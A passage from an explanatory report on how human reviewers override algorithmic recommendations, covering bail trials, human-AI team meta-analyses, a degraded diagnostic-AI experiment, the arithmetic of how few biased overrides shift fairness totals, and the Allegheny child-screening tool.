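Judges also respond to recommendations for reasons largely unrelated to the information they contain about the defendant. The economist Albright studied bail decisions in Kentucky, where judges received recommendations in only some cases. A recommendation to be lenient increased lenient decisions in borderline cases by 30 to 40 per cent. McKay (2025) explains in *Who decides?* that this happened even though the predictions of risk had not changed. Albright suggests that a recommendation makes a mistake less damaging for the judge, who can point to it if a released defendant commits a crime.

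Fear of blame can also make reviewers override less. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that judges facing re-election were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain just before the vote. They went back to normal shortly afterwards, and misconduct by defendants hardly changed. An override rate can therefore fall sharply because an election is near, even if neither the software nor the judges have improved.

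### Dane County: a trial with the score hidden in half of the hearings

The Austrian employment service could have shown its score to only some advisers. Dane County, Wisconsin, ran a similar experiment with bail decisions. From mid-2017 to the end of 2019, the county randomly determined whether the court official at a defendant's first hearing received the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a set of risk scores based on age and criminal record, together with a recommendation. The official could release the defendant on a signature, without payment, or require cash bail.

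The earliest analysis, *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), found little overall effect on decisions. In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024), Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues used interim data on 1,891 cases to examine whether the decisions had become more accurate. When the official did not see the recommendation, the decision differed from it in 30.1 per cent of cases. Seeing it reduced this disagreement by about a fifth, to 24.5 per cent. In 162 of the 232 overrides, the official released someone on a signature when the PSA recommended cash bail.

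A randomised trial deals with the unseen outcomes. A mistake means either releasing someone who then causes trouble or demanding bail from someone who would have behaved well without it, and nobody can count the second kind of mistake. But if 1,000 hearings are randomly chosen to be held with the score and 1,000 without it, both groups will contain about the same number, *N*, of people who would behave well if released.

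- Without the score, the official releases 700 people, of whom 560 behave well and 140 don't. The mistakes are 140 + (*N* − 560).
- With the score, the official releases 750 people, of whom 595 behave well and 155 don't. The mistakes are 155 + (*N* − 595).

In this invented example, the difference is 15 − 35 = −20, so the score prevents 20 mistakes per 1,000 hearings. *N* is unknown, but it cancels out in the subtraction. This method doesn't work for software that decides alone, because no group of defendants had their bail set that way. Ben-Michael and colleagues could only calculate an upper and a lower limit for that comparison.

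In the real data, the score made no significant difference to the number of mistakes. The PSA alone would have done worse than the official, mainly because it would have required bail from too many people who would have behaved well. For violent crime, the official did better even if an unnecessary demand for bail counted as only about a third as bad as releasing someone who then committed a violent offence. The researchers also had Llama 3, a language model, decide from the same facts, and it was too harsh as well. That model is now long out of date, so its results are little evidence of what current ones could do.

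Ben-Michael and colleagues present these numbers to illustrate their method, not as the trial's final results. Danser, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF*, summarise the final report, which reaches a similar conclusion. Officials who saw the score moved towards the recommendations. Among defendants with the second-highest score for new crime, 45 per cent were released on a signature when the official saw the score, against 58 per cent when the official did not. But 28 per cent of defendants in the group with the score were accused of a new crime, against 27 per cent in the group without it, a difference that could easily be chance. Missed court dates, days in jail and measures of racial fairness did not differ significantly either.

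Danser and colleagues offer two explanations, which they call best guesses. The PSA may have been poor at telling risky defendants from safe ones in Dane County, where people with high scores missed court only a little more often than people with low scores. Or bail itself may have made little difference. By their estimate, only about 5 per cent of defendants would misbehave if released on a signature but not if released on bail. If this is right, even the best algorithm or the wisest override could not have prevented much crime, because the choice between a signature and bail had little effect on it, though that choice mattered a great deal to defendants who could not find the money.

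The software beat most judges in one bail study and did worse than the official in the other, partly because the studies used different methods. The Dane County comparison evaluated the PSA's actual recommendations, including how strict they were. The PSA recommended bail in more than a third of cases, whereas an official working without it required bail in a quarter. Angelova and colleagues removed any difference in strictness before comparing, so a tool that ranked people well but set its threshold too low would have passed their test and failed the one in Dane County. The tools also differed in quality, and the scores in the larger city predicted misconduct well. Whether judges should override less therefore depends on the tool they use, and an office can't rely on another office's study to settle the question.

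### People and AI together: better than people, worse than the best of the two

Looking beyond bail, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, pooled experiments on generative AI from many fields, including 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers as of October 2026. People working with AI did clearly better than people alone. But in the experiments that also tested AI alone, the combination did worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better.

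They measure these differences in standard deviations, using a statistic called Hedges' *g*. If people alone average 70 points on a test, with a standard deviation of 10, then the average gain of 0.53 means that people with AI score about 75. The average loss against the better of the two was 0.35. If the AI alone scored 80 on the same test, this would put the combination at 76.5. (The two averages come from different sets of experiments, so they need not fit together on one test.)

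The result resembles that of the researchers' first meta-analysis, in 2024, which covered 106 experiments, mostly with older kinds of AI. It found a gain of 0.64 over people alone and a loss of 0.23 against the better of the person or the AI alone. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) points out that much depended on which was stronger. When people were better than the AI, working together gave a further gain of 0.46. When the AI was better, adding a person led to a loss of 0.54 compared with leaving the AI alone. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the losses occurred in decision tasks, while tasks such as writing showed gains, and that the studies from 2022 and 2023 showed no clear effect in either direction. The 2026 update, based almost entirely on new studies, found a loss again.

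A plausible reason is that people who are better than the AI at a task can also recognise its mistakes, while people who are worse at it often take the AI's correct answers for mistakes. This weakens the case for human review as a way of improving accuracy, because organisations tend to buy software for the tasks it does better than their staff. As the software improves, more reviewers will do harm on average when they override it.

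The update's findings call for caution because only 171 of its 1,955 comparisons included the AI alone, and results varied enormously between experiments. In many of the experiments, people wrote or solved problems with a chatbot, which isn't much like reviewing a recommendation. AI agents also searched for the papers, read them and extracted the data, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each step, though a second AI system using a different developer's models largely agreed with the first. The update's agreement with the 2024 result, which people had compiled by hand, makes a serious error less likely.

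The comparison an office needs depends on whether it must have an adviser. If the law requires an adviser to decide Marta's case anyway, the office should ask whether the adviser decides better with the score than without it, which is probably true on average. If the office is considering adding an adviser to check software that already works well, it should ask whether the adviser improves on the software's results. A supplier can truthfully advertise that its software improves staff decisions even if the staff make the software's results worse.

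### What makes an override more likely to help

The best bail judges seem to have differed from the others in how they used information that the algorithm lacked. Angelova and colleagues found that they overrode the algorithm about as often as other judges did, and for defendants who looked similar on paper. To test whether the additional information helped, the researchers trained a new algorithm to predict the judges' decisions from recorded facts alone. The best judges made better decisions than the ones predicted for them, so whatever else they took into account must have helped. The weaker judges made worse decisions than the ones predicted for them, so they would have done better by applying their own habits consistently to the recorded facts and ignoring everything else.

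The file contained both useful and useless extra information. In a survey, the better judges said they gave more weight to mental health, drug use and money, while the weaker ones gave more to demographic factors such as race. This difference matters for whether review reduces bias or adds to it. The weaker judges also gave too much weight to an out-of-state address. Marta's adviser faces a similar choice between her former employer's offer to take her back, which is strong evidence about her prospects, and her accent, which is almost irrelevant to them.

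Doctors provide a more encouraging case. The HEART score adds up points for a patient's history, heart tracing, age, risk factors and a blood test to estimate the danger behind a chest pain. *Hospital Admission Despite Low-Risk History, Electrocardiogram, Age, Risk factors, and Troponin (HEART)*, a 2026 study, examined emergency patients whom doctors admitted despite a low score. These patients were more likely to have a major cardiac event within 30 days, even after the researchers allowed for known risk factors. The doctors had apparently noticed something that the score did not capture. Unlike a detained defendant, an admitted patient can still have the event, so researchers can observe the outcome after either decision. Admission may affect the recorded outcome, though, because hospital doctors can treat a problem early or find one that would otherwise have gone unrecorded.

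Reviewers need time to collect such information. In a four-minute interview, a Polish clerk could hardly learn anything beyond the form's questions. But time doesn't explain why some bail judges did better than others, since they all worked from the same kind of report and held equally short hearings. None of these studies gave some reviewers more time than others, so the case for longer appointments rests more on common sense than on measurement, though it is still strong if the alternative is 15 seconds per question.

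The feedback reviewers usually get can mislead them about when to trust their own judgment. After hearing a case in which a defendant on pretrial release had been arrested for a serious violent crime, the weaker judges detained more low-risk defendants unconnected to that case, and their decisions became no more accurate. A court could instead send each judge a yearly summary of how the defendants they released against the software's advice had behaved, alongside figures for other judges' similar defendants. The summary would have nothing to report about defendants they detained against that advice, so even good feedback would teach judges more about when they are too lenient than about when they are too harsh.

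Another approach is to divide the work between the person and the software. Vaccaro and colleagues found better results in experiments that did this, though those experiments may also have differed in other ways. Marta's adviser, for example, might be good at checking whether her file is up to date and could leave the arithmetic to the software. Offices could also show the score only when it is likely to help. Ben-Michael and colleagues calculated that in Dane County this would have meant showing it only for defendants with many risk factors, and that doing so would have reduced mistakes by only 1 percentage point.

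### Judging first

If a recommendation influences how people see a case, it seems sensible to make them decide before they see the recommendation. Psychologists call this a form of cognitive forcing. The researchers who studied approval fatigue among users of AI agents recommend it, and some earlier experiments suggested that it can reduce over-reliance. But a trial with heart sounds, published in *npj Digital Medicine* in November 2026, gives reason not to depend on it.

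Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, asked 48 participants to classify 40 recordings of heartbeats as normal or abnormal. The researchers describe all 48 as physicians, but 18 were final-year medical students. Half of the participants saw the AI's verdict before they answered. The other half answered first, then saw the verdict and could change their answer. The researchers told everyone that the AI had been 96 per cent accurate in earlier tests, but they had edited its verdicts so that its accuracy fell over four blocks of ten recordings, from 90 per cent to 60, 50 and finally 0. In the last block, the on-screen picture of the sound also came from a different recording.

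The participants' accuracy fell from 81 per cent in the first block to 58 per cent in the last. In the first block they did worse than the AI, so they must have rejected some of its correct verdicts. Later they did better than the AI but worse than people working without it, so they must have accepted some of its wrong verdicts. So within a single session, they trusted the AI too little when it was good and too much when it was bad.

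Judging before seeing the AI's verdict did not improve accuracy overall. In the last block, people who had judged first got 52 per cent right, compared with 65 per cent for those who had seen the verdict from the start. With 24 people in each group, the size of this gap is uncertain, but its direction is the opposite of what the researchers expected. The first answers of those who judged first stayed about equally accurate throughout, but they had often started with the right answer and then changed it.

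Schlicker and colleagues suspect that the participants doubted themselves before they doubted the AI. As the AI deteriorated, participants' confidence in their own first answers fell sooner than their trust in the AI, although those answers were no worse than before. Someone who keeps disagreeing with a system that is supposedly 96 per cent accurate may reasonably conclude that they are the one making mistakes. Only six of the 48 participants mentioned unprompted that the system had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly about changes, 18 said they had noticed.

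A laboratory task with headphones leaves out much of what a doctor would know about a real patient, and few systems go from 90 per cent to nothing within 40 cases. A slower decline might give doctors more time to notice, or it might be harder to spot. Nearly half of the participants had no professional experience, although experience did not affect the results. Judging first may also have benefits that the trial did not measure, such as maintaining diagnostic skills, but it cannot be the main protection against software that has stopped working. Schlicker and colleagues would give hospitals and developers more responsibility for that protection, because they can track results across thousands of patients, while a doctor sees only one at a time.

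## How far a few overrides move results from the intended values

An override that suits one jobseeker also affects the office's totals, and many of a commissioning body's aims concern such totals. Tschiatschek and colleagues argue that reviewers can change these totals substantially even if they rarely override. Simple arithmetic supports this claim, provided that the overrides mostly go in the same direction and are concentrated in a small group. The paper's experiments add much less support.

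### Intended, embodied and realised values

Philosophers of technology distinguish a system's *intended values*, which people want it to serve, from its *embodied values* and *realised values*. If Marta's office wants immigrants and people born in the country to get training at equal rates, equal access is an intended value. It is also an embodied value if the designers built the system for that purpose and the system produces equal access when people use it properly. A badly built system may not embody the value its designers intended. The realised values are the ones the system serves in actual use, and they can differ from the embodied values because staff may use the system in ways its designers didn't expect.

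This distinction helps an office decide what to fix. If the software recommends training at equal rates but the final decisions are unequal, the office should look at how its advisers use the software. If the recommendations were never equal, instructing the advisers won't help much, and the office has to change the software. If everything works as planned but still does harm that nobody foresaw, the office has to revise its aims. One bad month isn't enough evidence for any of these conclusions.

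"Proper use" is harder to define when overriding is part of the job. Marta's office asks its advisers to use their judgement, so an override isn't misuse. On this reading, the software embodies equal access only if the rates stay equal after the usual overrides, and the office can't check this by testing the software alone.

### A formula for choosing an algorithm

Tschiatschek and colleagues describe the commissioning body's choice with a formula. From the algorithms available, it picks the algorithm A with the highest score

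F(A) = g(A) + Σ wₘ ρₘ(A).

Here g(A) measures how well the algorithm meets the main objective, such as predicting correctly who will find work. Each ρₘ (rho) is a statistic about society that stands for one value, such as the change in women's unemployment. The weight wₘ is the importance the commissioning body gives to that value, and Σ adds up the weighted statistics for all the values.

Suppose the office has only one such value, equal rates, and measures it as the negative of the gap between the two groups. Algorithm X predicts 80 per cent of cases correctly and leaves a gap of 10 percentage points. Algorithm Y predicts 78 per cent correctly and leaves a gap of 2 points.

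- With a weight of 0.5, X scores 0.80 − 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.75 and Y scores 0.78 − 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.77, so the office picks Y.
- With a weight of 0.1, X scores 0.79 and Y scores 0.778, so it picks X.

The choice between X and Y switches at a weight of 0.25, where the office would give up 2 points of accuracy to narrow the gap by 8. Few offices will have written down such a weight, but any office that chooses between X and Y makes this trade-off.

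F(A) describes what would happen if everyone followed the algorithm. Reviewers may not follow it, so the model allows them to override at most a fraction ε (epsilon) of all recommendations. If ε is 0.02, they can override up to 20 of 1,000. This limit could be a formal rule or an estimate of how many overrides the reviewers have time for.

### Twenty overrides among a thousand jobseekers

Suppose 800 of the office's jobseekers were born in the country and 200 are immigrants. The software recommends training for 40 per cent of each group, which is 320 people born in the country and 80 immigrants. The advisers override 20 recommendations, or 2 per cent of all cases, each time refusing a course to an immigrant. The share of immigrants who get training falls from 40 to 30 per cent, while the other group's stays at 40. A quarter of the immigrants whom the software recommended have lost their course,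 although an override rate of 2 per cent would look negligible in an annual report.

The general rule follows from counting. In a group of n people, one override changes the group's rate by 1/n. If there are N people altogether, the reviewers can make at most ε × N overrides, and each one has the most effect in the smaller group. The largest possible change in the gap is therefore

ε × N ÷ (size of the smaller group).

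In the example, this is 0.02 × 1,000 ÷ 200 = 0.10, or 10 percentage points. The table shows the same 20 overrides with smaller groups of different sizes.

| People in the smaller group, out of 1,000 | Largest change in the gap from 20 overrides |
|---|---|
| 500 | 4 points |
| 200 | 10 points |
| 100 | 20 points |
| 50 | 40 points |

In the last row, the software recommends 20 of the 50 people, so the advisers could refuse all 20. In even smaller groups, the formula overstates the effect because the advisers have too few recommendations to reverse.

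Fairness measures that cover fewer people are even easier to shift. Equal opportunity, for example, compares only the members of each group who would actually benefit from the course. If 80 immigrants would benefit, and all 20 whom the advisers refuse are among them, the immigrants' rate on this measure falls by 20 ÷ 80, or 25 percentage points.

Blum, Okoroafor and colleagues (2023), in *On the Vulnerability of Fairness Constrained Learning to Malicious Noise*, proved a similar bound for training data that someone has tampered with. If a fraction α of the records is corrupt and a group makes up a share r of the data, the rate at which a fixed rule favours that group can appear to change by at most α ÷ ((1 − α)r + α). With 2 per cent corrupt records and a group of 20 per cent, the limit is 9.3 percentage points. This is slightly less than 2 ÷ 20, or 10 points, because the false records also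 make the group larger. They also conclude that a small group is the easiest to affect. The result matters to any office that retrains its software on overrides, because a few one-sided decisions could make a fair rule look unfair in next year's data.

These are worst cases. If the advisers still refuse 20 people whom the software recommended, but without regard to where they were born, they will on average refuse 16 people born in the country and 4 immigrants. That leaves 304 of 800 and 76 of 200, or 38 per cent of each group. An override rate of 2 per cent is therefore compatible with a gap of 10 points or with no gap.

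Advisers can produce a large gap without planning it together. If the office has 20 advisers with 50 jobseekers each, each adviser only has to refuse one immigrant whose language skills seem too weak for the course. Every refusal might have a defensible reason, and nobody could spot the pattern in a single adviser's files. Real overrides can lean in one direction. *Man and machine* mentions a sentencing study in which race, age, marital status and employment all predicted when judges departed from the algorithm's advice.

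In the formula, a gap of 10 points with a weight of 0.5 produces a loss of 0.05, which is more than the 0.02 by which Algorithm Y beat Algorithm X. An office could spend months choosing between two products and then lose more than the difference between them through 20 overrides.

Limits on the override rate don't solve this problem. The State of Minnesota's *Statewide Risk and Needs Assessment Policy (Draft)* calls for further investigation if staff override the assessment tool in more than 10 per cent of cases. In the training example, advisers could refuse courses to all 80 recommended immigrants with an override rate of only 8 per cent. The draft also requires staff to document a clear reason for each override and get it approved. This is more useful, but the approver may also see one plausible case at a time. An office that cares about equal rates should count its overrides by group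 and direction, so that it can easily see if, for example, all 20 people refused courses were immigrants.

### When the less accurate algorithm is the better choice

Overrides can also change which algorithm an office should buy. Tschiatschek and colleagues construct an example to prove that even if reviewers can override only a fraction ε of cases, a commissioning body that ignores these overrides may choose the wrong algorithm (their Observation 2).

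Suppose Marta's office can buy one of two products, Forecast or Profile, and only wants as many correct decisions as possible. Among 1,000 jobseekers, Forecast is right about 800 and Profile about 790. Advisers can override 50 recommendations, so ε is 0.05. Forecast's mistakes come from events that nobody can foresee, such as a factory closing, so the advisers can't correct them. Profile's mistakes come from out-of-date records, such as the entry about Marta's mother, and the advisers find these mistakes by talking to people. They correct 50, which brings Profile to 840 correct decisions, while Forecast stays at 800. An office that tested only the software would buy Forecast and get 40 more cases wrong than it would with Profile.

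The proof works for any ε, as long as the two accuracies differ by less than ε and reviewers can correct enough of the weaker algorithm's mistakes. It shows that this can happen, but not how often. The advisers in the example are unusually good, because all 50 of their overrides are right. If 30 were right and 20 were wrong, Profile would only tie Forecast at 800. The bail judges' overrides mostly made matters worse, which suggests that this standard is hard to meet.

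The two products must also make different mistakes. Algorithms trained on the same records often make mistakes about the same people, and advisers who can correct a shared mistake could presumably do so with either product. If so, Profile's lead after review can't exceed the number of cases that only Forecast gets wrong. The example needs at least 40 such cases. If there were only five, the office could gain at most five correct decisions by choosing Profile.

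In *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2020) modelled a person who accepts the software's confident recommendations and works out the other cases alone. Extra accuracy doesn't help on cases that the person would solve anyway, so the researchers trained the software to maximise the team's score rather than its own accuracy. The team gained 1 point for a correct decision, lost 1 point for a mistake, and lost half a point when the person worked out a case. The researchers assumed that the person always gets the answer right when working alone, so the person should accept any recommendation with at least 75 per cent confidence to get the best expected score.

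On hospital data about patients' deaths, a simple model's expected payoff rose from 0.694 to 0.760, although its accuracy fell slightly. But expected payoff also rises when software is more confident in its correct answers. When the researchers counted only right and wrong decisions, the payoff fell from 0.800 to 0.765, and it fell on all four real datasets they tried. The argument that an office should judge the person and the software as a team is sound, but training software to improve the team's results was harder than the theory suggests.

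Song, Shahkar and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Collaboration with Misaligned Preferences*, show that a person can choose better with an algorithm that makes different mistakes than with one that shares their preferences. In their example, a driver picks the best of three routes 90 per cent of the time and otherwise confuses it with the second best. A route planner that ranks the routes as she does would show her the top two, which is the choice she finds difficult. A planner with a different ranking might show her the best and the worst, and she would then choose correctly every time. This works only if the planner includes the best route.

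*On the Fairness of Machine-Assisted Human Decisions* (Gillis, McLaughlin and Spiess, 2021) reports a similar result for fairness, based on a formal model and a laboratory experiment. Participants estimated how well people had done on a maths test, with the average score of similar people as a guide. When that average combined men and women, participants on average rated women lower, although women had done better. When they saw separate averages for each sex, the difference nearly disappeared. The results were preliminary, and most of the bias seems to have come from misunderstanding how education and scores were related for each sex. Even so, software that ignores where Marta was born might pass a fairness test when assessed alone, yet leave her adviser's mistaken belief about immigrants uncorrected.

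A commissioning body rarely knows in advance how its reviewers will behave. Tschiatschek and colleagues suggest that it could choose the algorithm with the best result under the worst decisions reviewers could make:

A* = arg max over A of [ min over π in Π(A) of F(π) ].

Here π is a policy, or rule for the final decisions, and Π(A) contains every policy that reviewers can bring about when the office uses algorithm A. "Min" gives the worst policy for each algorithm, and "arg max" selects the algorithm whose worst policy is best.

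For Forecast, the worst reviewers would turn 50 correct decisions into mistakes, leaving 750 correct. For Profile, they would leave 740. The rule therefore picks Forecast, the choice Observation 2 warns against. Different accuracies wouldn't help, because the worst reviewers subtract the same ε from any algorithm that starts with at least that much accuracy, so the ranking stays as it was without reviewers. The rule can change the choice only if reviewers could do more damage to one algorithm's results than to another's. For example, if Profile allowed overrides in only 1 per cent of cases, its worst result would be 780 and the rule would pick it.

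The worst-case rule makes sense for an office that has reason to fear sabotage or strong prejudice. Most offices would learn more by testing both products with their own advisers, because only a test would show which mistakes the advisers catch.

### Two fair offices and an unfair total

Each office of an employment service can treat its own jobseekers equally while the service as a whole does not. Suppose the North office approves training for half of the jobseekers in each group, while the South office has less money and approves a fifth of each group.

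| | Born in the country | Immigrants |
|---|---|---|
| North | 200 of 400 (50%) | 50 of 100 (50%) |
| South | 20 of 100 (20%) | 80 of 400 (20%) |
| Both offices | 220 of 500 (44%) | 130 of 500 (26%) |

Both offices can truthfully report demographic parity, yet the overall gap is 18 points because most immigrants live where training is scarce. With parity in each office, the overall gap equals the difference between the offices' approval rates multiplied by the difference between the shares of each group living in the North. The approval rates differ by 30 points, and 80 per cent of people born in the country live in the North compared with 20 per cent of immigrants, so the gap is 0.30 × 0.60 = 0.18. If those shares were 52 and 48 per cent, the same difference in funding would produce a gap of only 1.2 points.

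The simplest remedy is to move 75 training places from North to South, so that both offices approve 35 per cent, but advisers can't do that. If each office kept its present number of places, equal rates overall would require North to approve at least 75 of its 100 immigrants but no more than 175 of its 400 other jobseekers. Both offices would have to treat their own jobseekers unequally to achieve this, and an adviser who sees only one office's cases would have no reason to do so. This is why Tschiatschek and colleagues conclude that reviewers need some form of global coordination. They suggest showing reviewers running totals, but an adviser in the South who saw the gap would still have no more places to give.

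The same problem occurs in federated learning, in which phones, hospitals or other sites train a shared model without pooling their data. *Mitigating Group Bias in Federated Learning* (Wang, Lee and colleagues, 2023) proves that perfect parity at every site can coexist with an overall gap of any size. In its example, one department of a college admits 20 per cent of both sexes and another admits 80 per cent. Of the 100 women, 90 apply to the stricter department, and 90 of the 100 men apply to the other, so the college admits 26 per cent of women and 74 per cent of men.

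They also proved the reverse, that parity overall can hide large gaps at every site. *LoGoFair* (2025) repeats this point for sites with different populations. Head office therefore can't work out the overall gap from the gaps its offices report. For example, averaging the zeros from North and South gives zero, whatever the overall gap is.

A service can work out the overall gap from the number of applicants and approvals in each group at each office, without seeing personal files, so monitoring it takes little work. Wang and colleagues also give an upper limit for the overall gap, which is the largest gap at any site plus a measure of how much the mix of groups varies between sites. For North and South this limit is 300 points, which is useless because no gap can exceed 100. For the offices where the shares were 52 and 48 per cent, it is about 8 points, still well above the actual gap of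 1.2. A service can therefore use the limit to rule out a large gap only if its offices have a similar mix of jobseekers.

### The experiments with house prices

Tschiatschek and colleagues wanted to test how much reviewers affect a commissioning body's values, but most public datasets on employment contain no information about individuals. So they instead used a well-known set of 506 records on neighbourhoods around Boston, with 13 features each, and trained a model to predict whether a neighbourhood's house prices were above the median. They simulated the reviewers by changing the model's decisions or by training a second model with different aims.

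Their model had to predict prices while keeping its decisions independent of two sensitive attributes, a column about Black residents and the property tax rate. For each attribute, the researchers calculated a penalty,

ρ = | average of (x − x̄) × d |,

where x is a neighbourhood's value, x̄ is the average value and d is 1 if the model selects the neighbourhood and 0 if it doesn't. Take four neighbourhoods with tax rates of 1, 2, 3 and 4, which average 2.5. If the model selects those with rates of 3 and 4, the penalty is (0.5 + 1.5) ÷ 4 = 0.5. If it selects those with rates of 1 and 4, the penalty is zero, because the selected neighbourhoods have the same average as all four.

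The researchers gave the penalties weights of 0.5 for the column about Black residents and 0.25 for the tax rate. They then looked for other weights that would have led to the same decisions in at least 99 per cent of cases, and found a wide range. They interpret this as reviewers "blurring" the commissioning body's values, since someone who changes 1 per cent of decisions could be applying any of these weights. But 1 per cent of the 506 records is about five, so choosing between two sets of weights that agree on the other 501 makes little difference to the decisions. The experiment shows that it is hard to infer someone's values from their decisions, but not that the results moved far.

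A more instructive experiment simulated reviewers who were always right. The researchers replaced randomly chosen recommendations with the true answer and repeated this 1,000 times. As the number of corrections grew, the model's decisions on average became less fair by both measures. This makes sense, because training had moved the model's predictions away from actual house prices to make them fairer, and each correction moved one back. An adviser who knows exactly who found work in the past could likewise undo an office's attempt to change that pattern. The same number of corrections had widely varying effects, depending on which cases the reviewers changed. But the researchers rescaled both measures to run from 0 to 1, so their graphs don't show whether the loss of fairness would matter in practice.

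In the final experiment, the researchers tested coordination by splitting the neighbourhoods into two parts. They compared the penalties (lower is better) under a single policy for everyone and under two local strategies. In the first strategy, local reviewers corrected some decisions to match the true answer. In the second, they pursued the commissioning body's aims, but only within their part.

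| Strategy | Penalty, Black residents | Penalty, tax rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| One policy for everyone | 6.65 | 3.40 | 0.45 |
| Local corrections | 7.99 | 3.56 | 0.55 |
| Same aims, pursued locally | 5.94 | 3.88 | 0.48 |

The figures don't support Tschiatschek and colleagues' claim that the single policy offers the best trade-off. Pursuing the aims locally gave better results than the single policy in two of the three columns. If the weights were again 0.5 and 0.25, the local strategy's combined penalty was about 3.9, against 4.2 for the single policy, so it did better on both overall fairness and accuracy. The differences between strategies could also easily be due to chance, since they are not large compared with the penalties' standard errors, which range from about 0.2 to 0.6.

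The accuracy column gives a more basic reason for doubt. About half of the neighbourhoods lie above the median price, so a coin toss would have an accuracy of about 0.50. Two of the strategies did worse than that, and the one that copied some of the true answers reached only 0.55. It is hard to learn much about overriding good software from a model this inaccurate.

The data also have a serious flaw. Fairlearn's *Revisiting the Boston Housing Dataset*, a guide from a software library for testing fairness, explains that the column about Black residents contains 1000 × (share − 0.63)² rather than their share of the population. A value of 136.9 can therefore mean that 26 per cent of residents are Black or that all of them are. The dataset's creators assumed that a larger share of Black residents lowers house prices up to 63 per cent and raises them beyond that, but gave no basis for the threshold.

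The researchers split the neighbourhoods into two groups, divided at a value of 50 in this column. They probably used the column unaltered, in which case one group contained places where between 41 and 85 per cent of residents were Black, and the other combined mostly white suburbs with places where nearly everyone was Black. An employment service would be unlikely to divide its districts this way. The maintainers of two software libraries, Fairlearn and the widely used scikit-learn, strongly discourage using the dataset except for purposes such as teaching people about its problems (*sklearn.datasets.load_boston*).

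This doesn't weaken the case for coordination, which rests on the arithmetic of North and South. But the experiments shouldn't count as evidence of how much reviewers change results in practice.

### When one decision leads to another

The bound on overrides and the housing experiments both concern a single round of decisions. *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice* (Grand-Clément and Pauphilet, 2022) examines cases where each decision determines the options for the next, and finds that even rare overrides can do unlimited damage.

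Their two-step example could describe a doctor. Working alone, the doctor always uses a familiar treatment, and the patient does well. The algorithm recommends a new treatment that is slightly better if the right follow-up comes next. The doctor isn't used to the new treatment and would, by habit, choose a harmful follow-up. Patients are safe if the doctor always follows the algorithm or never does. But if the doctor follows each recommendation with a probability of 90 per cent, 90 of 100 patients start the new treatment, and 9 of those 90 get the harmful follow-up.

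With one set of values, the payoff is 0.55 for the algorithm alone and 0.50 for the doctor alone, but only 0.455 when the doctor follows 90 per cent of the algorithm's recommendations. Recommending the new treatment is worthwhile only if the doctor follows more than 95 per cent of recommendations. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet also prove that, at any level of compliance below 100 per cent, the loss can be arbitrarily large in some cases, because the harm from a wrong follow-up can continue for a long time. But if the doctor's usual follow-up is better than the recommended one, 90 per cent compliance gives a payoff of 0.635, which is higher than that of the doctor or the algorithm alone.

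Training can work in the same way. Suppose the software recommends a two-part payroll course for Marta. One adviser approves the first part in spring, but in autumn another overrides the recommendation for the second because money is short. Marta has spent months on half a qualification, which no employer recognises. She might have been better off if the service had used those months to help her look for a job. Overriding both parts in spring would have done less harm than overriding only the second in autumn, so the service should let advisers refuse the whole course at the start but require a much stronger reason to stop it halfway.

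## Whether human review corrects bias

If twenty advisers each refuse one immigrant, they can create a disparity that was not in their software's recommendations. Lawmakers usually hope that a person will instead correct unfairness in what the software recommends. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) covers 41 laws, guidelines and manuals that rely on this kind of human oversight. Twenty of them restrict decisions that software makes alone, 14 stress that staff keep their discretion, and seven ask for "meaningful" human input. Green found that these policies rarely cite evidence that people can do what is expected of them.

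Human review would remove bias at Marta's office only if her adviser noticed the bias, wanted to correct it, and overrode the recommendations it had distorted and no others. An adviser who overrides the wrong recommendations may add a second bias.

### What one adviser can notice

Suppose the software recommends training for 40 per cent of jobseekers born in the country and 30 per cent of immigrants, although both groups would benefit equally. An adviser who looks at ten files from each group will see about four recommendations for those born in the country and three for immigrants. A difference that small could easily be due to chance. In about 40 of every 100 such batches, immigrants would get at least as many recommendations as the other group.

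A standard formula gives the number of people the adviser would need to see in each group:

n ≈ 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two rates. The factor 7.84 reflects a common statistical standard, an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real gap and a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm when there is none. With rates of 0.4 and 0.3, the formula gives 7.84 × (0.24 + 0.21) ÷ 0.01, or about 350 people per group. With rates of 0.4 and 0.35, it gives almost 1,500 per group.

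An adviser who sees 40 jobseekers a week, eight of them immigrants, would need about six months to see enough people to detect the 10-point gap, and would have to keep a tally throughout. An office with twenty such advisers sees as many people in under two weeks, and a clerk with a spreadsheet could find the gap in an afternoon. The office is therefore better placed to detect the pattern, yet many policies give this task to individual advisers.

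Advisers can sometimes recognise the cause of a bias from a single file, without seeing the pattern across many. If the software records every foreign diploma as "no qualification", an adviser who knows that a jobseeker trained as an engineer in Damascus can spot the mistake. This works only if the adviser doesn't share the assumption behind the mistake. AlgoSoc's *Interactive workshop* (2025) describes a session in which researchers, officials and campaigners examined two real systems, one in health care and one in welfare. The participants concluded that reviewers found the software's unfairness hard to recognise because it was built on the reviewers' own biased intuitions. A workshop discussion is weak evidence, but the reasoning is sound, since an adviser who believes that immigrants drop out of courses will see nothing strange in their low scores.

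### Allegheny County: staff who departed from wrong scores

The best evidence that reviewers can help comes from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. When someone reports that a child may be neglected, county staff decide whether to investigate the family. Since August 2016, the Allegheny Family Screening Tool has shown them a score from 1 to 20, calculated from county records such as earlier reports and time in jail. The first version estimated how likely a child was to be reported again, or to enter foster care, within two years. The highest foster care scores triggered a "mandatory" investigation, which a supervisor could waive.

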